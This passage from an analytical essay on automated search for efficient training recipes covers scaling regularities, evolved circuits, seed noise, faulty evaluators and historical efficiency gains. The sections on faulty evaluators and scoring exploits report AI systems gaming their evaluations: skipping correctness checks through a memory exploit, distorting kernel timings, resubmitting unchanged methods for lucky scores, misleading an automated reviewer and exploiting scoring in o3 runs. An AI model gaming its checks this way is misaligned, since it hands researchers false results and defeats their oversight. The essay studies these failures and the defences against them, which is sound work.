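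In their results, however, some models from another group lay well off the expected curves. The suggested explanation, which they did not test, is weight tying, in which a model uses the same numbers to read tokens in and to predict them. If that is right, an ordinary design choice that takes a line or two of code can shift a relation that a change of architecture barely affects. How strange a recipe looks to people would then be a poor guide to which regularities it breaks.

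Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, found a similar pattern when they compared losses on separate portions of text. They trained GPT-style models with six optimizers, including Adam, Muon and Lion, and found that a better optimizer helped almost equally on all text. For models with 124 million parameters, they measured how closely each optimizer's losses across portions of validation text matched Adam's after removing the difference in average loss. The agreement exceeded 0.95 after 2,000 steps, on a scale where 1 means that the losses differ only by a constant. Moderate changes to the architecture also preserved the pattern, but data from a different source could break it.

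In terms of the model, a better optimizer raised R and left this D near zero. In the same experiments, however, the networks' parameters and internal representations had low similarity across optimizers, even though their losses moved together. A researcher who had worked out how one of these networks represents some concept might have to start again with another. If understanding a network means knowing its internal workings, regular losses aren't enough. But Adam and Muon are both standard optimizers, so this difficulty doesn't depend on automated search.

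Both studies identify data as the ingredient that matters, and the public test beds mostly forbid changing it. Even a search that could change the data might leave part of the chain from training loss to error rate intact. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports that the relation between training loss and test loss differs by dataset, but the relation between loss on the correct answers and the error rate follows roughly one trend whatever the training data.

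However, this evidence doesn't rule out a growing spread. People designed all the recipes in these studies, and Zhang and colleagues claim their result only for moderate changes of architecture. The studies suggest that ρ is small among ordinary recipes for the regularities they measured, but the argument is about recipes outside that range.

Lower training loss has also gone with worse results on downstream tests. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two Transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens. One had 64 layers and a width of 2,048, and the other had 256 layers and a width of 1,024, so they were about the same size by the usual rule (depth times width squared). The wider model had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tests. In another comparison, at one learning rate, a standard Transformer had a slightly lower training loss than the paper's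 own design, Keel, but again did worse on the tests. A search scored on training loss would have picked the weaker model both times. Two comparisons are too few to estimate ρ, but they show that a model with lower loss can be less capable when only depth, width or normalization changes.

*Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) offers weaker support. An image tokenizer turns pictures into tokens that a language model can predict. Among models with the same type of tokenizer, lower loss on image tokens was associated with better pictures. This relation failed across tokenizers, although loss on text given an image still tracked picture quality. The regularity therefore depends on one part of the recipe, the tokenizer. But each tokenizer gives the model a different prediction task, so the losses may not be comparable. Bits per byte solves a similar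 problem for text, and a contest with a well-chosen score might avoid this failure.

The likely sign of ρ depends on why a recipe is efficient. Many early gains come from repairing defects, such as the missing attention multiplier that Karpathy's agent found. Such repairs probably make a recipe more like those on which researchers measured the regularities, so ρ could be negative early in a search. The Transformers that Lourie and colleagues found easier to tune at scale also had the more modern placement of normalization.

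Positive correlations are more plausible where maintaining a regularity takes extra compute. A learning rate well below the point of instability slows training somewhat, and the safety margin does nothing for a score that comes from a single run. A search can therefore improve the score by raising the learning rate closer to that point. If this reasoning is right, stability should be among the first regularities to break, while maintaining the link between loss and benchmarks doesn't obviously take extra compute. Direct tests on discovered recipes are needed to measure how large these correlations are.

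### Precedents from evolved hardware

An electronic circuit is the clearest precedent for an efficient design that falls outside an abstraction. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure an FPGA, a chip whose logic cells and connections can be set by software, to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had to do this with 100 cells and no clock, even though each cell reacts in a few billionths of a second and the tones' periods are roughly 100,000 times longer.

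A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit. Thompson began with 50 random strings, tested each on the real chip for about five seconds, and bred the next generation from the better ones by recombination and mutation. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit separated the tones cleanly.

Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson held their values constant. He suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. He said the gates were "not being used to 'do' logic". Digital chips very reliably behave as networks of ones and zeros. This regularity holds because designers avoid the arrangements in which it fails, but nothing made the algorithm avoid them.

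Thompson also explains why efficient designs might be hard to understand. A human designer breaks a system into small parts, restricts how they interact, and repeats this at higher levels, because nobody could design the whole system directly from the physics. These restrictions make a circuit understandable but use extra silicon. A search algorithm that scores only the final behaviour doesn't need them. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human design would need significantly more silicon, though he admitted that a genius designer might prove him wrong. The corresponding claim for recipes would be that the habits that keep training understandable also use extra compute, but nobody seems to have shown this in general.

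The circuit was fragile, but less so than its reputation suggests. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, describe it as exploiting the manufacturing peculiarities of a particular chip. When Thompson moved the circuit to another region of the same chip, the best individual lost about 7% of its score, while another member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect. A hundred more generations restored full performance. The circuit also worked across the 10°C range it was exposed to during evolution, but not reliably outside it.

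Lehman and colleagues collected 32 such cases from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. One is almost a textbook example of extremal Goodhart. Physicists had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms and wanted to find new low-energy arrangements. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model was invalid but gave a very low energy. When the physicists patched the model, the algorithm found another impossible arrangement. In a different project, nobody had thought to limit the thickness of the lenses, and an evolved lens system that beat the best known designs by a factor of two included a lens more than 20 metres thick.

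The collection also contains counterexamples. Two researchers evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and expected the well-known solution in which each light sensor controls the opposite wheel. Many of the robots instead approached the light by spinning. This looked inefficient, but it coped better with high speeds and with differences between individual robots, and it got stuck in corners less often. Spinning succeeded because spinning solutions took up a very large part of the search space, while the classical solution needs a delicate balance and took up only a tiny part. The result bears on the premise that the best recipes are unusual ones, because a design that seemed unusual to people was common among those available to the search.

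Researchers sent in these stories because the results had surprised them, and the editors chose the best from 90 submissions. The stories show that search can do such things, but not how often. The same is true of the sequel, *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which adds 26 cases from modern machine learning. In its account of Go, David Silver, who led the work at DeepMind, says that AlphaGo Zero first rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, and only later dropped some of them in favour of its own. Recipe search might likewise find familiar improvements before unfamiliar ones. Go players now study the program's patterns, so unfamiliar results don't have to remain obscure.

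Recipe search differs from these precedents. Thompson's algorithm tested about 250,000 circuits, while Karpathy's two-day run tested roughly 700 edits. Thompson's algorithm changed bits at random, whereas a coding agent has learned from human papers and programs, so its proposals probably start close to human practice. The agent also produces code that people can read, even if the trained network is as opaque as one from a standard recipe.

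The carbon and lens failures came from simulated or incomplete descriptions of the world. Scoring a recipe by training a model on real text rules out some of these failures. But a five-minute run is a proxy for a full-size run, and a recipe may depend on the conditions of that short run, as Thompson's circuit depended on temperature.

As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and with a range of supply voltages. A recipe search could similarly score every candidate at several model sizes, with several random seeds and on different hardware. Thompson expected no loss of speed, because the chips could work in parallel. Training runs can also happen in parallel, but each one uses compute that the search could have used to test another candidate.

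## How much of a record gain is measurement noise?

Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds end at slightly different losses, and researchers call this variation seed noise. A search that tests each candidate once and picks the best will therefore tend to overstate the winner's gain, an effect called the winner's curse. A recipe that leads only because of a lucky seed is not an exception to the compute frontier.

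### The shrinkage formula

Let s be an edit's true effect, counted as positive when the loss falls, and let n be the error in measuring it. The search observes only their sum, y = s + n. Suppose that s and n are independent and normally distributed around zero, with spreads σ_s and σ_n. The best estimate of s from y is then a straight line through zero, and its slope is the covariance of s and y divided by the variance of y. The covariance is σ_s², because the error is unrelated to the effect. The variance is σ_s² + σ_n². Therefore

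expected true gain = observed gain × σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²)

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates, so trying more of them increases the winner's observed gain without changing the fraction of it that is real. Averaging m runs per candidate raises that fraction, because it replaces σ_n² with σ_n²/m.

This example assumes seed noise of 0.0013 in loss at the scale of the NanoGPT speedrun, and a spread of 0.0005 in the true effects of candidate edits. *Cosine TTT scheduling with per-layer lr* (mrdavtan, 2026), an entry in a similar contest, suggests that the noise figure is about right. It reports a standard deviation of 0.0010 bits per byte over three seeds, which is about 0.0017 in loss per token. On the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, an edit that lowers loss by 0.0005 saves about 0.4% of compute at the speedrun's target loss, slightly less than the average change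 that Karpathy's agent kept.

With one run per candidate, the real fraction is

0.0005² / (0.0005² + 0.0013²) ≈ 0.13

The best of 100 candidates, each tested once, would appear to lower the loss by about 0.0035 but would really lower it by about 0.00045. Running every candidate eight times would roughly halve the winner's apparent gain, to 0.0017, and double its real gain, to about 0.0009. About 54% of the apparent gain would then be real.

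Testing 100 candidates eight times each takes 800 runs. But a search limited to about 100 runs still does better by testing 12 candidates eight times each, for an expected true gain of 0.0006, than by testing 100 candidates once each.

These percentages depend heavily on the assumed spread of true effects:

| Spread of true effects | Real share, 1 run | Real share, 8 runs | Real share, 31 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
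| 0.0002 | 2% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.0005 | 13% | 54% | 82% |
| 0.0013 | 50% | 89% | 97% |
| 0.005 | 94% | 99% | almost 100% |

Early in a project, when the script still contains large mistakes, a single run is usually enough to tell whether an edit helps. Once the agent has fixed those mistakes and the remaining edits have small effects, most of the change in score measured by a single run is luck, so late records deserve more suspicion than early ones.

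The assumption that edits have no effect on average is also optimistic, since most changes to a tuned script probably make it worse. Suppose the average edit raises the loss by 0.001. The best of 100 single-run candidates would still appear to lower the loss by about 0.0025, but on average it would actually raise it by about 0.0005, so the search would accept a harmful edit as a record. Something like this may explain why removing parts of the best recipe in Prime Intellect's search, with some retuning, improved it by about 20 steps. The removed parts may have looked good by luck, or they may have helped until later changes made them redundant.

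Most of the improvement in the overnight autoresearch session is real, although some of the 23 edits the agent kept are probably useless. If none of the session's 126 edits had any effect, a rule that accepts any new best score would still have accepted about four of them, because noise alone produces new best scores, though less and less often. If the noise was about 0.001 bits per byte, luck would account for roughly 0.0026 of the total fall of 0.0282.

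### One validation set, used many times

Rerunning a recipe with new random seeds corrects for lucky training runs, but not for a recipe that happens to suit the particular text or questions in the validation set, because every new run is scored on the same set.

Sampling error from the validation set is probably a small problem for loss on text. If the difference in loss between two recipes has a standard deviation of 0.3 across tokens, its average over autoresearch's 21 million validation tokens has a standard error of about 0.00007, or somewhat more because neighbouring tokens aren't independent. Variation between seeds is many times larger. So a model from a lucky run really does have a lower loss, but the recipe won't reliably produce another like it.

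Small benchmarks give noisy scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small language models. The agents were searching for changes to later training rather than for compute efficiency, but the search loop was similar. Their score combined three to five benchmarks of about 200 test examples each. An accuracy near 50% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues warn that this noise biases the best score among roughly 150 methods upwards.

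The researchers therefore kept one benchmark for each fault hidden from the agents. The top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, so selection alone had not produced the gains. But when the researchers optimized only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize. They also used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it was no longer a clean test of the chosen method. For the final check they used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another, because they had not used its results for selection.

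### Faulty evaluators

Seed noise has a standard deviation of 0.0013, so it almost never shifts a run's result by more than 0.005. A defect in the evaluator can produce an error of any size, so the larger the gain, the more likely it is that the evaluator is wrong. The shrinkage formula doesn't reduce gains from such defects enough.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI publicly acknowledged a flaw in its evaluation of the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and an evolutionary search to write faster GPU kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) had reported speedups of up to 381 times on a single operation, although the median over 250 tasks was only 1.34 times. Outsiders tried to verify the claimed speedups and failed. The company admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check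 for correct output in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the correction at length. Sakana AI apologised, repaired the evaluator and promised to revise its results. Its *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents the revised work.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a new search on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a standard test of kernel writing. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when tasks with exploitable flaws were excluded. Some kernels that exploited such flaws had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The lower average is still a useful gain, but the first average made the gain look several times larger.

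KernelBench had several unrelated weaknesses. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the evaluator ran the correct reference kernel before the candidate, so a candidate could pick up the reference's results instead of computing its own. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a timing fault in which a system trained by reinforcement learning distorted the measured time by opening extra streams, which are separate queues of GPU work. The reported speedup was 18 times, but the computation was no faster.

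*Kernel Contracts* (2026) traces Sakana's problem to a benchmark that checked only particular input shapes, although a kernel is supposed to work for every shape in its declared class. Recipe searches have a similar problem when they test only one model size and people read the result as true of the recipe in general.

A training search can also produce a false score without changing the evaluator. In autoresearch, the agent is allowed to rewrite the attention code. If an edit accidentally let the model see the token it must predict, the loss would fall sharply, and the locked evaluation file would still output the lower loss as the score.

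### Agents that exploit the scoring rule

Some false gains come from what the agent chooses to submit. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 methods and excluded 39 (2.4%) after confirming cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Most of the other cases involved attempts to mislead the automated reviewer or training data that imitated the benchmarks.

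An agent that optimizes only its score gains more by re-running an unchanged recipe than by doing research. With noise of 0.0013, the best of five runs beats the recipe's average by about 0.0015, which is three times the effect of an edit one standard deviation better than average in the earlier example. Careful researchers also re-run recipes, and differ only in reporting the average instead of the best run.

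None of the cheating methods became a reported result in the Anthropic study, and the only one to reach the top three on its leaderboard was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked. But the 2.4% rate covers only detected cheating, among agents that, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, weren't trying hard to evade detection. The rate can be far higher elsewhere. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that o3, an OpenAI model, exploited the scoring in 30.4% of runs on a set of machine-learning research tasks.

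False records can also spread. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest in which more than 1,000 people, most of them using coding agents, trained very small language models under tight limits. When an entry that broke the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied its idea and produced more invalid entries. Someone who later finds ten agents using the same technique might mistake the copies for ten independent confirmations.

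### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to rerun the winning recipe with fresh seeds and discard the run that got it selected. Eight new runs give an unbiased estimate of its loss with a standard error of 0.00046, which is precise enough to reveal when an apparent gain of 0.0035 is really close to zero, but not to establish a true gain of 0.0005. Measuring a difference that small with a standard error half its size takes about 54 runs each of the new and old recipes. That is about 108 runs in total, more than the 100 used to find the new recipe.

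Prime Intellect re-ran leading candidates on 8 to 31 seeds, and the speedrun's rules call for a significance test. But a threshold of p < 0.01 is meant for a single test. If an agent submits 100 recipes whose true average loss is exactly at the target, about one will pass by chance. The threshold should therefore be stricter when the search has tried more candidates, which means doing more runs.

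Testing on held-out data takes less compute, but the test becomes less independent with reuse. Each time people choose a recipe because it did well on the hidden set, they fit their choices a little more to that set, much as the agents fit theirs to the set they can see. Eventually someone has to build a new hidden set, which is harder for benchmarks than for plain text.

Chen and colleagues protected the evaluator by having a separate program load and score each trained model, while the operating system blocked the agents from accessing the hidden data. A second AI system read the code before training and rejected methods that used forbidden data. These safeguards take engineering work and extra model calls, and they also rule out some legitimate ideas. A protected evaluator can still be wrong, so Lange and colleagues varied the inputs and initial states and timed kernels in several ways.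 They also saved work by using language models to screen candidates before the hardware test, but these screeners were right only 73% to 82% of the time, so the test was still needed. Parameter Golf's organisers reproduced every leading record themselves. They built an automated triage system to decide which entries people should look at, because hundreds arrived on some days.

Re-testing every accepted change after each merge is the most thorough way to guard against useless changes, but it also takes by far the most training runs. The second merge requires two tests, the third requires three, and by the twentieth the total is 210. At eight runs per test, that is 1,680 runs, more than twice the 700 or so trials in which Karpathy's agent found its 20 changes. Occasional pruning takes far fewer runs, and accounted for about 5% of Prime Intellect's total.

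### Noise and the evidence about regularities

The winner's curse reduces the number of exceptions that search collects. In the model of residuals and deviations, suppose a recipe's true residual has a correlation of 0.5 with its deviation from some other regularity. With perfect measurement, the winner of 1,000 trials deviates from that regularity by 1.6 standard deviations on average. If only 13% of the observed gain is real, it deviates by about 0.6, because the search is mostly selecting lucky random seeds.

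Better measurement removes this protection. With eight runs per candidate, the winner's average deviation rises to about 1.2. A lab that verifies its results carefully gets recipes that really are more efficient and, if the argument is right, more of whatever comes with that efficiency.

Noise also makes a search's own log poor evidence for or against the argument. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as only 0.18 in single-run scores, so noise might hide a strong relation between gains and side effects from a researcher who found almost none. Evaluator faults mislead in the opposite direction, because a falsely low loss alongside ordinary benchmark results makes a recipe seem to have broken the link between loss and ability.

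Noise can also hide real damage. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but with 200 or 300 questions per test, their check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. For all ten faults, the selected method passed this check but scored below the original model on a test of following instructions. For five of them, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Chance alone would produce ten drops out of ten about once in a thousand times, though the runs weren't fully independent because they shared the same prompts and some of the same starting models.

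## Have past efficiency gains followed a trend or come from rare exceptions?

Some of the gains that automated searches find survive re-testing. People who doubt that these searches select exceptions argue that the gains are mostly small and fit the rate at which training has improved for years. That is reassuring only if the earlier improvements did not change other regularities.

The usual figure for the historical rate of efficiency gains comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of published language models. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. This is an estimate of total progress, so we can't use it to identify which inventions were responsible.

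The smoothness of the curve is also partly an assumption. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author worked on the estimate, the statistical model treated progress as exponential growth that depends only on the date, so the fitted curve would be smooth even if actual progress came in jumps. The central estimate is about 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. Over ten years, the low end compounds to about 58× and the high end to about 10¹⁸×. A search that improved recipes by 2× a year and one that improved them by 20× a year would both fall within this interval.

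Gundlach and colleagues cite a further objection from Parker Whitfill that compute and measured efficiency are correlated across the historical models, and that correcting for this might cut the estimated total about tenfold.

### Reverting one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues tested past efficiency gains by training models with old and new recipes. They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, reverted one component at a time, and retuned the learning rate. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is poor, but it was the lowest loss that every version could reach.

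| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing signals before each sublayer instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of token positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| Choice among three common learning-rate schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains don't multiply when the components are combined. The individual gains from normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule have a product of 3.55×, but when the researchers reverted all four at once, the fitted curves gave a gain of only 1.33×. With the earlier step from the LSTM to the Transformer included, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the four Transformer components, since dividing out their combined gain leaves about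 6× for the LSTM step in both the predicted and measured totals.

They suggest this is like putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably work worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Reverting one component of a modern recipe to an older version likewise makes the old component look worse than it was in its original recipe. The size of the effect is uncertain, because individual training curves gave 2.7× for the four components instead of 1.33×. But separately measured gains can together overstate a recipe's total gain even when each measurement is accurate.

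### Two changes that depended on scale

The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. The advantage grows with scale because the Transformer's scaling exponent is larger. Extending the curves to a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2017 gives a gap of about 77×, somewhat above the 60× that Ho and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

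The extrapolated efficiency gain from the LSTM to an early Transformer is 352× at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, taken as a typical budget for 2023. This assumes that developers of the early Transformer divided compute between model size and data as Kaplan and colleagues advised.

Switching from Kaplan's division of compute between model size and training data to the one Hoffmann and colleagues recommended (often called Chinchilla scaling) adds a 3.7× efficiency gain at the 2023 compute budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without training any models. They assumed that Hoffmann's formula for loss was correct, used it to work out the loss that Kaplan's division would give, and then found the least compute that would reach the same loss with Hoffmann's division. The calculated gain grows with compute, from almost nothing at 10^19 operations to about 18× at 10^24. It is unclear which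 advice the developers of many historical models followed, so the historical gain could have been smaller.

The remaining improvements contribute about 2.6×. Of this, 2× is a rough estimate from other papers for mixture of experts, and the rest is the 1.33× from the four Transformer components. The total is

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

A gain of 3,360× is about 11.7 doublings. The move to the Transformer accounts for 8.5 of them, the new division of compute for 1.9, and everything else for 1.4. The first two changes, whose benefits grew with compute, therefore make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Most of the changes that the researchers tested gave gains of less than 2×.

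One exception, the Transformer, was a new architecture with a different exponent, although several earlier studies had found that exponents varied little between architectures. The other gain came from correcting a regularity that people had measured wrongly. Later work attributed Kaplan's error to the small size of the models, how parameters were counted, and a fixed warm-up period for the learning rate. Researchers didn't publish the better rule until 2022, five years after the Transformer was introduced, even though thousands of people could study the architecture openly.

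### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

The 3,360× total works out at 2.1× a year. It is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small omitted inventions or errors in their exponents could explain the difference. (Over the same eleven years, 22,000× is about 2.5× a year, slightly less than the 2.83× usually quoted with it.)

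The total depends most on the exponents. The largest Transformers in these experiments took about 2 × 10^17 operations to train, so the 2023 figure extends the curves by a factor of about 65,000. If the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, with the measured losses at 10^16 operations held fixed, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain across this range. Epoch AI describes an earlier version of the paper as "heroically extrapolating", and reports that this version put the total above 20,000× at 10^23 operations, about eight times the compute used for the current figure.

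The results may also understate how well LSTMs can perform. There has been little research on how to scale them, so better hyperparameters could narrow the gap or change the exponent. Similarly, researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent much worse than Adam for Transformers, until later work found settings that made it nearly as good.

The strongest evidence is that the gap grew from 7.9× to 29× within the measured range, because this doesn't rely on a long extrapolation. It makes it likely that the Transformer brought a large gain that depends on scale. The exact figure of 352× is much less certain.

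### The speedrun was mostly ordinary ideas

The evidence from the NanoGPT speedrun is different. In April 2026, METR classified the contest's 77 records, which together gave a speedup of about 31×, as shallow, moderate or deep ideas or breakthroughs. Shallow ideas were changes such as upgrading a software library or adjusting a hyperparameter, while moderate ideas took expertise to adapt. Deep ideas were new or came from an unexpected field, and breakthroughs were original research that others adopted widely.

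Shallow and moderate ideas together supplied about 21× of the 31× gain, leaving about 1.5× for the rest. On a logarithmic scale, they account for about 88% of the gain. Coincidentally, the two exceptions have the same share in the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues.

The only breakthrough in the *modded-nanogpt* contest was the Muon optimizer, which cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a gain of 1.26×. Several less original changes produced larger gains. Moving to a newly released attention library cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, or 1.43×, and one record that combined several known architecture changes gained 1.47×. Counting two later records that refined Muon and spread its work across the GPUs raises its contribution to about 1.6×. Muon also mattered outside the contest, because the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it.

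METR also classified the ideas by origin: those taken directly from papers or libraries gave a 6.7× speedup, adapted ideas 3.0×, and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6×. Muon was the only invention in the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. METR rated all four records credited to AI agents as shallow or moderate, similar to its ratings of recent human records. One person made the ratings with help from an AI coding agent, and the speedrun's history includes only ideas that worked.

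Even among ordinary ideas, some saved much more time than others. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* estimates the time saved by each of 16 ideas during part of 2025. The estimates total 28 seconds, and the four largest account for half of that.

The gains per record have shrunk too. The first 20 records brought the time down to 2.99 minutes, an average gain of about 15% per record. The next 57 brought it down to 1.43 minutes, an average gain of about 1.3% per record. By June 2026 people had reached 79.7 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) then announced a faster time from the company's automated system. Wang (2026) gives that time as 77.34 seconds, and BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* gives it as 77.5.

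The speedrun is consistent with the other history. Contestants started from a Transformer, so the largest exception was already in the baseline. They also trained a small model to a fixed loss, so gains that depend on scale could not grow. Some of the 31× speedup came from faster code rather than less arithmetic.

### How exceptions can produce a smooth trend

A single invention can produce years of steady progress if people keep increasing compute. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, the advantage of an early Transformer over the LSTM grows roughly as the 0.33 power of compute:

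0.089/0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.33

Compute for notable models grew by about 4.1× a year, and 4.1^0.33 is about 1.6. So if developers had invented nothing after 2017 and only trained larger Transformers, their efficiency would still have risen by about 60% a year relative to the LSTM, though not relative to the Transformer. That trend would be smooth because compute grew smoothly.

If that explains much of past progress, efficiency should have improved more slowly at small, fixed scales. METR cites two analyses that put the improvement since GPT-2 at about 1.6× to 1.7× a year in arithmetic operations. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that the dollar cost of matching GPT-2 fell about 2.5× a year, but that includes cheaper hardware. The slower rate fits the explanation, but these comparisons start in 2019, so they leave out the move from the LSTM.

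A smooth trend can also come from repeatedly keeping the best of many attempts. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves a theorem about this. Its recipes are combinations of ingredients that raise economic productivity, but the mathematics applies to any such search.

Suppose a search has tried K independent recipes. Let Z be the quality of the best one, and let T(x) be the probability that a single recipe has quality above x. If the distribution of quality is continuous and T(x) falls steadily as x rises, then by the theorem, K·T(Z) approaches an exponential random variable with mean 1 as K grows.

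Let T(x) be the chance that a single recipe beats x, and let Z be the best of K recipes. Z is no better than x if none of the K recipes beats x, which has probability (1 − T(x))^K. When T(x) = m/K, this probability is (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. K·T(Z) therefore approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1, so T(Z) is about 1/K on average. After a thousand tries, the next try has roughly one chance in a thousand of setting a record, whatever the distribution of recipe quality.

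The distribution does affect how much better the records get. In a model that Samuel Kortum published in 1997, and on which Jones builds, quality has a Pareto tail:

T(x) = x^(−β)

Substituting this into the theorem shows that Z grows as K^(1/β). If the number of tries grows exponentially at rate g, the best recipe improves exponentially at rate g/β. With a thinner, exponential tail, T(x) = e^(−θx), the best recipe improves only as log(K)/θ, so the same growth in tries improves quality linearly over time instead of exponentially.

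As an example, let x be a recipe's compute-equivalent gain over a fixed starting recipe, with β = 2 in the Pareto case and θ = 1 in the exponential case. Suppose the total number of recipes tried quadruples every year. The table gives the median gain of the best recipe so far.

| Recipes tried | Best gain, Pareto tail | Best gain, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 38 | 7.3 |
| 4,000 | 76 | 8.7 |
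| 16,000 | 152 | 10.0 |
| 64,000 | 304 | 11.4 |

In the Pareto case the best gain doubles every year, but records come irregularly. One year in four has no record. Thousands of new recipes produce an average of ln 4, or about 1.4, records a year. Half of the records improve on the previous one by more than 1.41×, and one in a hundred improves on it by more than 10×.

The trend looks smooth over a decade because these irregularities don't accumulate. At any point there is a 90% chance that the best gain lies between 0.58 and 4.4 times the square root of K. The ratio between those limits stays the same while the typical best gain rises about a thousandfold in ten years. The best gain therefore follows a nearly straight line on a logarithmic plot, even though every record-setting recipe was more extreme than all those before it.

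Many small improvements can also produce exponential growth. Jones assumes that each of N ingredients may be included in a recipe or left out, so there are 2^N possible recipes. If N grows exponentially and researchers can evaluate all the combinations, even a thin-tailed distribution produces exponential growth. Records then become smaller and more frequent. The speedrun looks more like this case, because the rate rose from about 2.5 records a month before mid-January 2025 to about 4 a month afterwards, while the average gain per record fell. The longer history of language models, in which one change supplied most of the gain, looks more like Kortum's case.

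Real recipes aren't independent draws, since each one builds on earlier ones, and the speedrun's overall progress slowed instead of staying exponential. The units matter too. Jones points out in his slides that if the logarithm of a quantity has an exponential distribution, the quantity has a Pareto distribution. Gains that seem to have a fairly thin tail when measured in log compute can therefore have a fat tail when measured in compute saved.

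### What keeping pace with the trend implies

A search that improves efficiency at the historical rate could be finding many ordinary recipes or a few extreme ones. The historical rate already includes gains from an architecture that changed the scaling exponent, so matching it is poor evidence that a recipe preserves other regularities. Faster progress is also poor evidence that recipes break them, because it could come from many fixes that leave those regularities intact.

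The record of individual changes is more useful, and it mostly supports the sceptics. Neither undoing four widely adopted improvements at once nor switching the optimizer changed the exponent much. If an automated search mainly makes such changes, the exponent will probably stay about the same. There would probably still be an occasional exception, which might account for a large part of the total gain.

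The researchers tested the scaling of the four components only together, so opposite effects on the exponent could have cancelled. The shift of 0.004 in the exponent is small, but it adds a factor of roughly 1.7 when compute grows 100,000-fold, which is more than the 1.33× that the four components gave at small scale.

The exponent is also only one regularity, and people had reasons besides efficiency to adopt these components. Gundlach and colleagues note that the newer normalization method and learning-rate schedules saved little compute but made training more stable and reliable. An agent scored only on loss is not rewarded for stability or reliability, so the human record may make automated search look safer than it is.

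### Recent progress may come mostly from data

Most of this evidence concerns architecture and optimizers, which may account for only a minority of recent progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They chose a representative recipe and collection for each year, trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 operations, and scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, improvements in data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and improvements in the model recipe by a factor of 3.7.

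The best data by this measure came from better filtering of web text, for example with a classifier trained to predict which pages improve a model. Patel and Han describe the two kinds of gain as mostly independent, because the sum of a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the combined gain is again smaller than the product of the separate gains. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives about 44×, but their joint estimate of 1.57× a year comes to about 15× over six years.

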